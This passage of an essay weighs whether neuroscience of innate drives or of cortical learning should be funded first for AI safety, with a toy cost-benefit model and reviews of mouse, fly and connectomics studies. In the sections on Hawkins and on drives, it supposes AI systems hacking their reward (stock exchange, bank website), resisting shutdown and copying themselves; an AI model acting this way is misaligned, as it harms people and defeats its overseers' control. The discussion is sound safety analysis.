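For the mouse paper, *a* is the 0.24 months estimated earlier. To get *b*, suppose there is a 20% chance that the relay works as the team thinks and has a counterpart in humans, and a 25% chance that safety researchers could then use it. Suppose also that nobody else would have found the relay for 24 months, since nobody else is looking.

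0.2 × 0.25 × 24 months = 1.2 months

So b/a is 5, and the paper helps as long as w2/w1 is below 4, meaning that a month of total time is worth less than four months of lead.

| Assumption | a | b | b/a | Helps while w2/w1 is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.24 | 1.2 | 5 | 4 |
| Mouse drives carry over to humans half as often | 0.24 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| AI agents make adoption of the learning rule three times as likely | 0.72 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
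| The relay turns out to be of little use | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Never |

A funder can use the ratio to judge whether a project is better than doing nothing, but not to rank projects. A modest catalogue of hypothalamic cells might have an a of 0.01 and a b of 0.1, for a ratio of 10. If lead and total time are worth the same, the catalogue still does only about a ninth as much good as the mouse paper, because both its effects are small.

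### How much a month of total time is worth

People sometimes defend a project by claiming that it advances safety by two units for every unit of capability. In the model, this means b/a is 2, which is enough only if a month of total time is worth less than a month of lead. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks most such projects do more harm than good. In *a note about differential technological development*, he asks readers to imagine that making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of work. People working in parallel can do 900 of those in five-year pieces. The other 100 form four strands that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 of the parallel person-years.

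w2 looks very large in Soares's example only because AGI is 26 years away in it. Losing two years would make no difference if AGI were 40 years away, because the four strands would finish anyway, or if it were 15 years away, because they wouldn't finish in either case. Total time matters a great deal near the point when some essential piece of work is about to finish, and much less at other times, but nobody knows when that point is.

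Soares is more sympathetic to some theoretical research on the nature of minds and goals, even though it might also speed up AI. He thinks the slow strands need this work, but asks researchers not to publish large advances likely to bring AGI closer. Finding out how learned concepts reach innate drives also looks like a slow strand, since it probably needs a new idea more than it needs more researchers. Measuring hundreds of hypothalamic circuits is more like work that many laboratories can divide among themselves. By Soares's standard, the relay in the mouse paper would therefore be a better reason to accept some risk than another catalogue of cells.

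AI agents could change which work has to be slow. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that the pace of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, raw effort or the tools for dividing and coordinating it, and gives teams of AI agents as an example of such a tool. If agents let people split up more of the safety work, each calendar year matters less and w2 falls. But the same agents would also let companies split up their own work, which would bring AGI closer.

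### What the model leaves out

A three-week lead in understanding the drives would be too short to use, because somebody has to turn that knowledge into code, test it, and persuade the builders to adopt it. If Byrnes is right about where neuroscientists work, the lead is currently negative, so the algorithms are on course to be understood first. Suppose they will be understood five years before the drives. If superintelligence follows an impressive brain-like system within two years, as he guesses, a project that shortens that gap by one month changes nothing.

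The model treats every month of lead as equally valuable, which makes sense only for somebody who is very unsure what the lead will be. Suppose the lead is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 240-month range, from ten years behind to ten years ahead. The mouse paper moves the lead by 0.96 months, so it has a 0.4% chance of moving it past the length people turn out to need. This seems too high for one paper about mice, since fifty such papers would move the lead by four years. Both a and b are probably too high, although the ratio between them may be about right.

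"The drives" also covers many separate things. A complete theory of hunger would greatly advance our understanding of the hypothalamus but would do little to help anyone build a compassionate machine. An estimate of b should count only the drives that somebody would want to install.

The two dates may also depend on each other. A theory of how social drives attach to learned concepts is hard to test without a system that has learned some concepts. In the extreme case, nobody can finish the steering side until the learning side is working, so the steering side can't have a long lead. Soares imagines a capabilities researcher arguing more broadly that safety work will be much easier with an artificial mind to study. He answers that only a few years will be left by then, and that fields often need a new generation of researchers before they find the right concepts. For drives, the difficulty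 may be less severe than it sounds, because animals already have both halves and the mouse team could test its relay in living mice.

### Hawkins and the cortex without drives

Hawkins thinks a machine copy of the cortex would be safe on its own. If he is right, the reason for studying drives first disappears. According to Sima's *AI will not destroy humanity*, Hawkins believes AI will spread misinformation and play a part in wars but poses no direct threat to human existence. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, in Scientific American, also dismisses the fear of a takeover, attributing it to a misunderstanding of AI.

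Hawkins compares the cortex to a map. A burglar and an ambulance driver can use the same street map, which has no motives of its own. In the brain, motives come from the older structures. A machine would have motives only if its designers deliberately added them, and they could add safeguards too, as carmakers add automatic braking.

Byrnes agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, but argues that nobody intends to build only a cortex. Hawkins himself accepts that robots sent to build a base on Mars would need some motive to do the work. The Transmitter makes a similar commercial argument, that companies will keep building AI that acts on its own because automation pays. Besides drawing maps, Monty's modules propose goals, which other modules break into smaller goals or the motor system carries out. These goals are only means to an end, so Hawkins could say that the end still has to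 come from outside, but somebody will supply it.

Hawkins describes motivation as a conversation between the old brain and the cortex. The old brain is hungry, the cortex suggests one path to food along a river and another across a field where tigers live, and the old brain rejects the route past the tigers. Byrnes asks what would fill the old brain's role in a machine. It probably has to be fairly simple code, because a second intelligent system would need motives of its own. But simple code can interpret very little of what it judges. A robot on Mars might need a lubricant for a gear in an oxygen machine. The judging code has no built-in concept of lubricant, so it has to learn that thoughts about lubricant tend to lead to something it already rewards. What it learns can drift from what the programmers meant, and their original rule can also be a bad one. For example, a machine that runs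 a company and is rewarded according to its share price could do very well by hacking the stock exchange.

*Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014) describes a talk in which Hawkins said that AI is not inherently dangerous but that the ability to self-replicate is. He thinks a machine would copy itself only if somebody programmed it to. Byrnes replies that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to stay switched on and copy itself, because it can't achieve the goal while switched off. He also points out that Hawkins's book has a section on how the cortex can thwart the old brain, which Hawkins favours. A machine with the same design might thwart its reward function in the same way.

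A more cautious builder could give the machine as few drives as possible, perhaps only a wish to learn about the world and to answer people's questions. Byrnes liked a similar idea for a while but gave it up, partly because he came to think that people use rewards to learn how to think, for example when to break a problem into parts and when to abandon a dead end. Patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio provide some support for this. Brain damage had dulled their emotions, and although their intellect was largely intact, they made disastrous decisions and often could not decide at all. A machine with almost no drives might be safe but not very useful, and its owner would be tempted to add more. Hawkins's position therefore holds only if every builder resists that temptation.

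### Language models and cheaper chips

If language models reach AGI first, the order in which people understand the brain may not matter. That would make the decision less important without changing which choice is better. Someone who multiplies a by 0.2 for this reason should also multiply b by 0.2, which reduces the mouse paper's good and harm to a fifth but leaves b/a at 5. A funder with that view should probably spend the money on making language models safe, unless knowledge of human drives helps with that too.

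Others object to delay itself. If people work out the cortex ten years later, they will have much more computing power ready for it, and the jump to superintelligence could be more sudden. A reader of Soares's post argued that the most important factor is how long people have between understanding the basic shape of AGI and facing superintelligence, and that each doubling of that time might improve humanity's prospects by half a percent to one percent. Keeping real systems close to the limit of what is possible could help lengthen that time. Another reader asked what seems to be the right question: why wouldn't research that speeds up AI simply bring both dates forward together?

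The objection is much stronger against holding back a whole field than against holding back one paper. If computing gets cheaper at the rate estimated earlier, its price falls by less than 1% during a week's delay, but by a factor of about 44 during a ten-year delay. But if Byrnes is right that a single gaming card is already enough, most of the sudden jump is possible today, and waiting makes it only somewhat worse.

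### Drives that nobody installs

Byrnes says that AGI will have human-like social drives, such as compassion, only if researchers work out exactly how those drives function and also convince developers to use them. If developers just reward the AI for a larger bank balance, he expects this to work well for a while, then fail catastrophically once the AI is clever enough to borrow money or break into the bank's website.

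In the model, this objection lowers the value of lead. Suppose someone would weigh lead and total time equally if builders were certain to use the knowledge. If she thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that they will use it, a month of lead is worth a quarter as much to her, so w2/w1 rises to 4 and the mouse paper does as much good as harm. If she thinks the chance is lower, she should oppose the paper.

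One in four might be too pessimistic, because builders do not want an AI that robs banks for them. They would have a selfish reason to install a tested drive that prevented this, if the drive did not make the product much worse. A paper that describes a drive in terms a programmer can use therefore increases both the lead and the chance of adoption much more than one that only lists the cells involved.

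### Whether anyone can predict well enough

Deciding which part of the brain to understand first assumes that people can predict what research will lead to, which critics of differential technological development doubt. The aeroplane made aerial bombing possible, for example, and engineers once hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig harbours and canals. David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described the general problem in 1980. People can still change a technology's course while it is young, but they cannot yet predict its effects. By the time they can, the technology is too well established to change.

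Sandbrink and colleagues answer with the example of low-emission energy, which governments deliberately sped up to reduce the damage from other technologies. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink (2024) renames the policy and distinguishes three kinds of technology worth speeding up: defensive, safety and substitute. Knowledge of social drives would count as a safety technology. The comparison with energy is limited, however, because a coal plant's carbon emissions can be measured, while no instrument can measure how much a brain recording will help with understanding motives and how much with understanding algorithms.

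Forecasts in this area have a poor record. In the same 2014 talk, Hawkins expected to finish reverse-engineering the cortex in less than five years. In about 2020, he guessed that it would take less than twenty. Byrnes puts superintelligent brain-like AGI between 5 and 25 years away, but says it could be more or less. The ordering argument still holds despite this uncertainty, because it depends mainly on which side a project helps more. The mouse team can be fairly confident that people will learn more about drives than about learning rules from a study of the relay, without knowing when either half of the work will be finished.

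Byrnes claims only that forecasts of this kind can beat chance, which is more useful to a funder than to a single researcher. Suppose a funder supports 100 projects of equal size and is right about 60 of them. If each mistake does as much harm as each success does good, the net benefit equals that of 20 successful projects. If each mistake does one and a half times as much harm, the net benefit is zero. A funder who is only slightly better than chance should therefore avoid projects that could go badly wrong on the learning side, even when their expected benefit looks good.

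In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), who also works at the Astera Institute, recalls having earlier described a different difficulty, that of bringing a liberal society's values and institutions, especially the market, into line with the policy. In neuroscience, market incentives currently work against this. Drug companies have a reason to fund research on hunger, and AI companies have a reason to fund research on learning, but nobody makes much money from knowing how compassion works. A funder who accepts the ordering argument will have to pay for most of the research on compassion without these companies' help.

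## Checking whether work on drives also advances learning algorithms

The break-even ratio is useful only if somebody can estimate a project's contribution to understanding learning algorithms separately from its contribution to understanding drives. Byrnes thinks researchers can mostly keep the two apart. Those studying drives ask how the brain decides that something was good or bad, while those studying learning algorithms ask how the brain changes once it has decided.

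A researcher who studies how the brain changes with learning needs only one thing that a rat likes and one that it dislikes, such as cheese and electric shocks. She can spend a career working out how the rat learns to get the cheese without asking why its brain treats cheese as a reward. Similarly, a researcher studying why company is rewarding can measure how hard a mouse will work at pressing a lever to reach another mouse, without knowing how the mouse's brain stores what it learned about the lever.

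A rival who knew AlphaZero's reward for chess, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, would be no closer to knowing how the program learns to win.

Byrnes's theory of laughter suggests an experiment that might explain a drive without advancing learning algorithms. He suspects that a small group of cells in the hypothalamus makes an animal laugh when two inputs arrive together, one linked to bodily arousal and the other to calm. Play often produces this combination because it involves mild signs of danger but no real threat. In the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, a 2025 podcast, he describes how to look for the cells. Researchers have already found the brainstem cells that trigger the movements of laughter. They could use a tracer that travels backwards along connections to find which cells send signals to those brainstem cells, then check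 whether any of them respond only when both inputs are present. The result would be a rule of about one line, and it is hard to see how anyone could use it to train a better network.

Byrnes admits that the separation is incomplete. In *Conclusion: Open problems, how to help, AMA* (2022), the last chapter of his series, he rates research programmes out of five stars. He gives five to working out human social instincts and minus five to working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms. Checking his own claims about neuroscience gets only three, partly because some of that work comes "uncomfortably close" to the programme he rates at minus five. So a funder who wants more proof of the two-subsystem model before funding work on drives may have to fund some of the research that Byrnes least wants done.

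### What cell types can and cannot show

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) offers anatomical evidence that evolution built the two subsystems differently. The paper starts from atlases of the whole mouse brain that several teams published in 2023. To make such an atlas, researchers measure which genes are active in each of millions of cells, group similar cells into types, and locate each type in the brain. For one of these atlases, Zizhen Yao and colleagues sorted about four million cells into 5,322 clusters.

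The atlases showed the greatest variety of neurons deep in the brain, in places such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Different areas of the cortex contain largely the same types in different proportions. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially varied. Richard Masland, an expert on the retina, had estimated that it might contain as many as 1,000 types of cell.

Chen and Macosko compared the number of types in each region with its number of neurons, which they took from a separate atlas. They describe the relationship as a power law:

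types = k × neurons^α

The exponent α describes how quickly the number of types grows as regions get larger. Chen and Macosko put it below 1 for the learning regions and above 1 for the steering regions. In a hypothetical example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types if α were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if α were 1.2.

Adam Marblestone, who wrote *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* and once worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team, explained to Patel why an innate circuit might need its own types of cell (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, 2025). Two neurons can connect without any learning if each carries proteins that the other recognises. The genome therefore probably dictates much of the wiring in a region with many types of cell.

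If evolution wired the steering circuits one by one, most findings about them will apply to only one circuit. That would support the case that work on drives can be separated from work on learning algorithms, and would lower the capability hazard.

But a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells compute or how they connect. The cortex could run any of several learning algorithms with the same few types. Pinker's side could also argue that evolution built specialised machinery in the cortex by wiring the same types differently in different places.

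The count also doesn't measure the size of the reward function. Chen and Macosko's example is swallowing, which requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of head muscles with breathing. Cells that do this need elaborate innate wiring but may have nothing to do with reward. An unknown share of the variety in the Steering subsystem could come from tasks like this.

The preprint has also not been peer reviewed, and it isn't independent support for Byrnes. Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for helping during the writing. The atlases don't depend on his theory, so the variety of cells is much better established than the explanation for it.

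### Drives that attach to learned concepts

A brainstem circuit can make a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards her. The circuit has no access to language, yet she may also flinch when a friend tells her there is a spider on her back. Byrnes explains this with circuits he calls Thought Assessors. The relay in the invented mouse study is one of them.

Each assessor learns to predict one innate reaction, such as flinching, from the activity of many neurons in the cortex. It keeps the inputs that help and weakens the rest. If the neurons that represent spiders are among the helpful inputs, the word "spider" can trigger the prediction and the flinch. According to Asterisk, Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors.

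Drives are hard to explain without also explaining some learning. *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety* lists Byrnes's chapters, which cover two kinds of learned predictor in chapters 4 and 5 and don't reach human social instincts until chapter 13. Marblestone's interview also covered both subjects. He had suggested that any patch of cortex might be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model is built to predict the next word. Soon after the discussion of spiders, Patel asked why developers couldn't train a model to predict any part of its input too.

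The best reply is that an assessor needs only a cortex that forms concepts and applies them to new situations, and would work the same way whatever learning algorithm the cortex used. Predicting a yes-or-no reaction from a set of signals is a basic exercise in machine learning. A theorist can therefore treat the cortex as a black box. This is harder for an experimenter, who has to record from a real cortex to show that a real assessor learned from it.

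To check whether her explanation of a drive also reveals something new about learning algorithms, a researcher can imagine replacing the cortex with an ordinary artificial neural network. If the explanation still works, it probably reveals little about how the cortex learns. If it depends on a rule for changing connections that isn't already in textbooks, she is also doing research on learning algorithms.

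The relay in the mouse study passes this test, but the supplementary figure does not. The team could have answered the sceptic by blocking signals from the cortex to the relay while some of the mice got to know their cage-mates, then restoring the signals and testing the mice straight away. If those mice had failed to respond to a cage-mate's sound and unblocked mice had responded, this would have shown that the relay needed the cortex to learn. It would not have shown when individual cells in the cortex change their connections, or which chemical they need to do it. The paper would have been less complete, and the team would have had to choose this design before collecting the data.

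Research on changing connections does not necessarily advance learning algorithms, because the Steering subsystem changes too. Chen and Macosko mention that puberty and weight gain alter the strength of competing drives. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes compares such changes to the variables that track a player's health in a video game. The game has to store these variables, but storing them is not a learning algorithm.

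### Dopamine and other shared sites

Some cells are involved in both calculating rewards and learning from them. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain receive signals about how well things are going, and the dopamine they release changes connections elsewhere in the brain. Anyone who records from them is likely to learn something about both processes. Byrnes has faced this overlap in his own safety work, which included a long post on dopamine in 2021.

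A single songbird paper could easily report findings about both drives and learning. As Asterisk describes, a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, its brain suppresses these error signals. The suppression is a fact about drives, since courtship is a bad time to practise. The comparison with the memorised song is more informative about learning, because it shows how a brain can grade its own performance without rewards from others.

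Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartment of the mushroom body, a learning centre. Safety researchers might take this as support for the idea of many Thought Assessors, but it could also give engineers the idea of training different parts of a network with different signals.

AI companies might well be interested. Marblestone told Patel he found it strange that developers train language models by rewarding a whole successful answer, without the running estimates of future reward that dopamine seems to help the brain learn. He also said he hadn't worked on AI since language models took off.

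But engineers already know how to build such estimates, since temporal-difference learning predates the dopamine recordings, and DeepMind's Atari program used a version of it. Developers who leave it out of their language models probably don't need a neuroscientist to explain it. This argument is strong for the standard account of dopamine but weaker for findings that account fails to predict, which new papers tend to report.

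The direction in which a project traces neural connections helps indicate whether it also advances learning algorithms. A team that traces the inputs to dopamine neurons is mostly studying how the brain calculates a reward, while a team that traces their outputs is mostly studying what the reward changes. The horizontal axis of a paper's main figure also helps. The paper is probably about drives if the axis shows hours spent alone or distance from a predator, but if it shows the number of training sessions, the paper is probably about learning, regardless of its title.

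### Reward functions as a missing ingredient

Marblestone's main argument is a more serious problem for the case for separation. He divides modern AI into three ingredients: the network's architecture, its learning rule, and the signals that train it. In Asterisk, he argues that AI researchers have largely mastered the first two and neglected the third. They prefer mathematically simple signals, such as how well a model predicted the next word. He suspects that the brain evolved many specialised signals, which go to different parts of the cortex and switch on at different ages, so that a growing brain follows something like a curriculum.

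If this is how people learn so much from so little data, then work on drives would be capabilities research, and a company that wants more capable AI should study the Steering subsystem.

One argument for Marblestone's view is that a reward for surviving or reproducing would arrive much too late to teach a young animal anything, so the animal needs earlier rewards for things like play and exploration. Another argument, which Patel pointed out, is that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would fit in a genome that is too small to hold a trained network.

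In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman showed how a model could learn something complicated from a simple innate signal. Their model starts with a crude detector for events in which one object makes another move. The object causing the movement is often a hand, so the model learns to recognise hands from the events it detects. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the model can then use hands to learn which way a face is looking, and a child who can follow someone's gaze can learn a great deal from adults.

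This shows that innate signals can speed up learning, but not that they are what AI lacks. Engineers can teach a program to recognise hands by giving it a large collection of labelled pictures. Language models have improved greatly with one very simple signal and an enormous amount of text. The argument about the genome shows only that the genome has room for many reward functions. Marblestone calls his view a hunch, and he also has a stake in it, since he is trying to raise money for brain mapping, which would be easier if the brain held what AI lacks.

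Some drives make AI more capable. Byrnes notes that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero. Curiosity also helps. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI gave a program a bonus for reaching situations unlike any it had seen. The program beat the average human score at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that earlier programs had struggled to find any.

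On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Byrnes said that curiosity involves a trade-off between competence and safety. It helps an inexperienced system explore, but nobody would want a powerful system to satisfy its curiosity in ways that harm people. Studying what makes an animal curious could therefore speed up AI development, though learning what reduces that curiosity might make AI safer.

Marblestone gives the strongest reply to his own argument. Summarising Byrnes's view for Patel, he said that a system needs far fewer drives to be intelligent than to have human-like social instincts and ethics. Curiosity and some interest in other people might be enough, and a system that starts out as a trained language model might need even less. Language models learned language without the eye contact that babies use to learn it. On this view, most of what researchers could discover about the Steering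 subsystem would help with safety and add little to capability.

This reply is in tension with his claim that training signals are the neglected ingredient. If people learn efficiently because evolution gave them many specialised signals, then many drives should help capability. He can hold both views if the signals that help people learn are mostly different from the ones that make them kind. Research on the signals that direct a baby's attention to hands and faces would then be close to capabilities research, while research on the circuits behind guilt and compassion would be much further from it. The two groups would still overlap, because an interest in faces presumably contributes to both learning and kindness.

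A toy model can help show whether work on a drive also advances learning algorithms. The researcher adds the drive to a simple simulated agent and sees whether the agent gets better at tasks unrelated to the drive. Suppose the mouse team programmed an agent to find company rewarding. If the agent just stayed close to others, the drive would look safe to publish. If it also learned new skills faster by watching them, the team would have to add that benefit to *a*, and the ratio of 5 would fall.

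### AI that is easier to direct

A finding about drives can also speed up AI development without improving any algorithms. If it helps developers make a system do what they want, the system is worth more, and investors will put more money into building it.

Safety research has probably helped to draw investment into AI once already. Chen and Macosko discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. This training often lowers a model's scores on some technical tests but makes it much more useful to people. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Researchers concerned about safety had helped to develop the method. It helped turn language models into popular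 products, and their success attracted a great deal of money to AI.

A social drive that worked in a machine could have a similar effect. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said he is more optimistic about AI because maternal instinct lets a baby influence someone much more intelligent than itself. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's framework could turn this idea into a research programme. If the programme succeeded, companies would easily find customers for machines that cared about their users.

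Partial success in understanding drives might be worse than none. A company whose early brain-like system kept cheating its reward function would have an obvious reason to slow down. If the company added a half-understood drive that stopped the small cheats but not the large ones that become possible later, it would lose that warning.

The main reply is that a drive makes AGI safer only if builders install it, and they are more likely to install one that improves their product. Companies also already have many reasons to build AI, so one more would add little. This reply is convincing when the drive prevents a catastrophe that ordinary training would not, but less convincing when the drive mainly makes today's products more pleasant to use, since companies would pay to develop such a drive anyway.

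A researcher can therefore ask who would pay for her result before AGI exists. If an AI company would fund it from its product budget, the result is likely to make money and speed up AI development. The way she describes the work to funders may also reveal that it affects capabilities. Patel suggested that Marblestone tell AI companies his research would help with safety and also explain how AI works, then ask for a hundredth of their projected 2030 budget. Marblestone replied that he had tried something like this seven or eight years earlier and found little interest. A researcher who makes that pitch should assume that her project affects capabilities.

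### Five papers, from drives to learning

A paper's main result is a more reliable guide to whether it advances learning algorithms than its title or the brain region it studies. The test is what someone who builds learning programs could use from that result if she had no interest in the animal. The five papers below are ordered by how much they offer her, from almost nothing to a working program.

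*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman et al., 2025) identifies two connected groups of cells in the mouse hypothalamus, one active during isolation and the other active when mice are reunited. These cells control how strongly a mouse seeks company and when it has had enough. Touch was necessary to satisfy the need for company.

This paper is clearly about drives. A programmer could implement the principle as a number that rises while the machine is alone and falls when it has company, which is about as complicated as a thermostat. The benefit for safety is also modest. Byrnes said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that the work was inspiring and useful context but didn't help him very directly. The paper doesn't explain how a mouse's need for touch relates to a human's attachment to a friend who lives abroad.

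Mice instinctively run from a dark shape expanding overhead, but they can learn not to if nothing bad ever happens. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) found that certain visual areas of the cortex have to be active while the mouse is learning. The mouse no longer needs those areas afterwards to hold back its escape, because the change takes place in a deeper region that can inhibit the response. The team also identified the chemical mechanism behind the change.

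This paper is about an instinct, but its finding is partly about learning, so it belongs somewhat closer to the middle. The part about learning is fairly harmless, because it concerns a change in one inhibitory region and engineers already know how to use one network to train another. The paper is also unusually relevant to safety, since it shows a learned system switching off an innate alarm, as Byrnes fears a machine might do. A study of the same reflex by Baier, Reinhard and colleagues, from the same year, is almost entirely about drives. They compared two species of deer mouse, one of which tends to run from the expanding shape while the other tends to pause, and traced the difference to a region of the midbrain.

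**Dopamine signal diversity.** Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to choose between two actions according to a sound. In one part of the striatum, dopamine signalled whether the mouse's action was one it didn't usually take in response to that sound, rather than whether the reward was better than expected. This action signal strengthens habits, but the mice also needed the ordinary reward signal to learn which habits were worth having.

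Dopamine is involved in both drives and learning, but this paper is mainly about learning. It explains how a signal affects the mouse's later behaviour but barely addresses why anything is rewarding in the first place. An engineer could try the arrangement by giving a program a second part that learns to repeat whatever the first part usually does. The hazard is still small, because theorists had proposed the idea before the experiment confirmed it.

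**Cortical credit assignment.** A neuron has thousands of inputs, and the brain somehow has to strengthen the right ones. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) tracked individual connections in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement, and found that a single neuron uses at least two rules. On the branches nearer the brain's surface, a connection tended to grow stronger if it was active together with its neighbours. On the lower branches, it tended to grow stronger if it was active when the whole neuron fired. Preventing the neurons from firing impaired strengthening only on the lower branches.

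This is clearly about learning, and it is the closest real equivalent to the supplementary figure in the mouse study. It doesn't help explain any drive. It also isn't a complete learning algorithm, because it doesn't explain how a connection gets a signal that the movement as a whole went better. Combining it with a good explanation of that signal might produce something valuable.

*Biomimetic model of corticostriatal micro-assemblies discovers a neural code* (Pathak, Brincat and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer model of circuits in the cortex and striatum, built from what is known about their cells and connections. The model learned to sort patterns of dots into two categories at about the same rate as laboratory animals, and with similarly uneven progress, though it wasn't fitted to recordings from animals doing the task. It also contained a group of neurons whose activity predicted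 mistakes. When the researchers went back to their animal recordings, they found similar neurons that they had overlooked.

This paper comes closest to advancing learning algorithms, because it already includes a program that learns, based on the biology. The program itself is no threat, since sorting dots is trivial for existing AI. But an AI developer could add a rule like the one Wright and colleagues measured and see within days whether the program learns better.

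## Choosing which neuroscience tools and programmes to support

A funder who pays for a microscope or a way of tracing neurons can't hold back only its hazardous uses, as a laboratory can leave one figure out of a paper, because everyone who buys or copies the tool will use it for their own questions. The mouse team wanted to know why company is rewarding, but later groups using the same equipment may want to know how the cortex learns, and some may work for AI companies.

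### How a tool differs from a paper

The ratio b/a still applies to a tool, but it now depends on who uses the tool. Suppose 100 laboratories would adopt a new method, 90 to study learning algorithms and 10 to study innate drives. Each of the 90 brings forward the understanding of learning by x months, and each of the 10 brings forward the understanding of drives by y months.

a = 90x and b = 10y, so b/a = y/(9x)

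A funder who values a month of lead and a month of total time equally needs b/a to exceed 2, so y must be more than 18 times x. If the funder could arrange for 30 of the 100 laboratories to study drives, y would only need to be more than about 4.7 times x. Adding up laboratories like this exaggerates both totals, because many of them would find the same things, but it shows how strongly the required ratio of y to x depends on the mix of users. A funder can improve that mix by funding researchers who will use the tool to study drives.

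Most tools would fail this test. A better electrode is about as useful in the cortex as in the hypothalamus, and if Byrnes is right about where talented researchers work, most of them would use it in the cortex. A tool passes only if it is much more informative about drives than about learning. Byrnes thinks connectomics, which maps the connections between neurons, is such a tool.

### What a map of the cortex records

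To make a connectome, technicians usually preserve a brain, cut it into slices about 30 nanometres thick, photograph every slice with an electron microscope, and use software to follow each neuron from one slice to the next. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that a connectome of the cortex mostly records what the animal has learned. In machine-learning terms, it contains a trained model's parameters and gives only indirect evidence about the algorithm that set them. Byrnes is not an expert on the techniques, but he has read hundreds of papers that trace connections by older, smaller-scale methods.

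Someone who downloads a language model's parameters likewise gets what the model learned without the program that trained it. But they also get the model's architecture, and a connectome would reveal the cortex's architecture too. Byrnes replies that neuroscientists have already written perhaps hundreds of thousands of papers on the cortex's structure, so better maps would add little.

In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022), Sven Dorkenwald, Nicholas Turner and colleagues tried to infer a learning rule from a map of neural connections. They looked at cases where one neuron in a mouse's visual cortex connects to another neuron twice. The two connections have had roughly the same history of activity, so a rule that depends on activity should make them similar. Connections were either small or large, with some further variation in size within each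 group. Two connections between the same pair of neurons tended to belong to the same group, but their sizes within that group were unrelated. Activity may therefore switch connections between two states, while the rest of the variation is mostly noise.

This pattern in a static map is evidence about the cortex's learning algorithm, but it is weak evidence because many different learning rules would produce the same pattern.

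Researchers in the MICrONS project, a large American collaboration, recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos. They then mapped the same cubic millimetre of tissue, which held more than 500 million connections. In one of the project's main papers, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025), Zhuokun Ding and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect to each other, even across different layers and areas. Artificial networks they trained on a simple classification task developed similar wiring patterns.

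That last result supports Byrnes's case. If an artificial network trained by standard methods ends up wired like the cortex in this respect, researchers can't infer from the wiring which learning rule the cortex used.

A second MICrONS paper is less convenient for him. In it, Casey Schneider-Mizell and colleagues found that many inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, connect selectively to particular kinds of neighbouring cell, even where several kinds are mixed together. This looks more like part of the cortex's design than something the mouse learned from videos. An engineer could try a similar arrangement in an artificial network, though the paper gives no particular reason to expect an improvement.

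A much smaller map has revealed more about learning. In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in mouse hippocampus* (2025), Marco Uytiepo and colleagues labelled the neurons that were active while mice learned an association, and later mapped a small part of the surrounding tissue. The labelled neurons had more of an unusual kind of connection, in which one output site contacts several other cells. They did not preferentially connect to each other, contrary to what the textbook slogan "fire together, wire together" would suggest. The team could find this because they knew which cells had taken part in the learning. The MICrONS researchers had no comparable information, since their mouse was only watching videos.

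A funder who accepts Byrnes's argument should therefore apply it to plain maps of the cortex and be more careful with projects that label or record cells while an animal learns. Even plain maps that reveal little about learning today could reveal more later, because they will still be online when better methods of analysis arrive. Jain and Lichtman (2026), two leading figures in connectomics, expect AI to turn such maps into predictive simulations of neural circuits.

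### What a map of the hypothalamus would show

Byrnes expects connectomics to be far more useful in the hypothalamus and brainstem, because a complete map would cover all their specialised circuits, not just those involved in a disease. Researchers would still have to interpret the map and run follow-up experiments.

The existing mouse and human maps don't yet offer this. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Andrew Payne complain that the fragments mapped so far leave out the deep-brain structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. They want a map that includes those structures so that people designing reward functions for AI can draw on it. Both have a stake in the proposal. Payne works at E11 Bio, which develops brain-mapping technology, and Marblestone works at Convergent Research, which helped set up E11.

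Fruit flies provide the best evidence that a map can expose innate circuits. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of the whole fly brain, built from its connectome and predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. The simulated neurons were very simple and did not learn. When the researchers switched on the cells that sense sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a real fly needs to start feeding.

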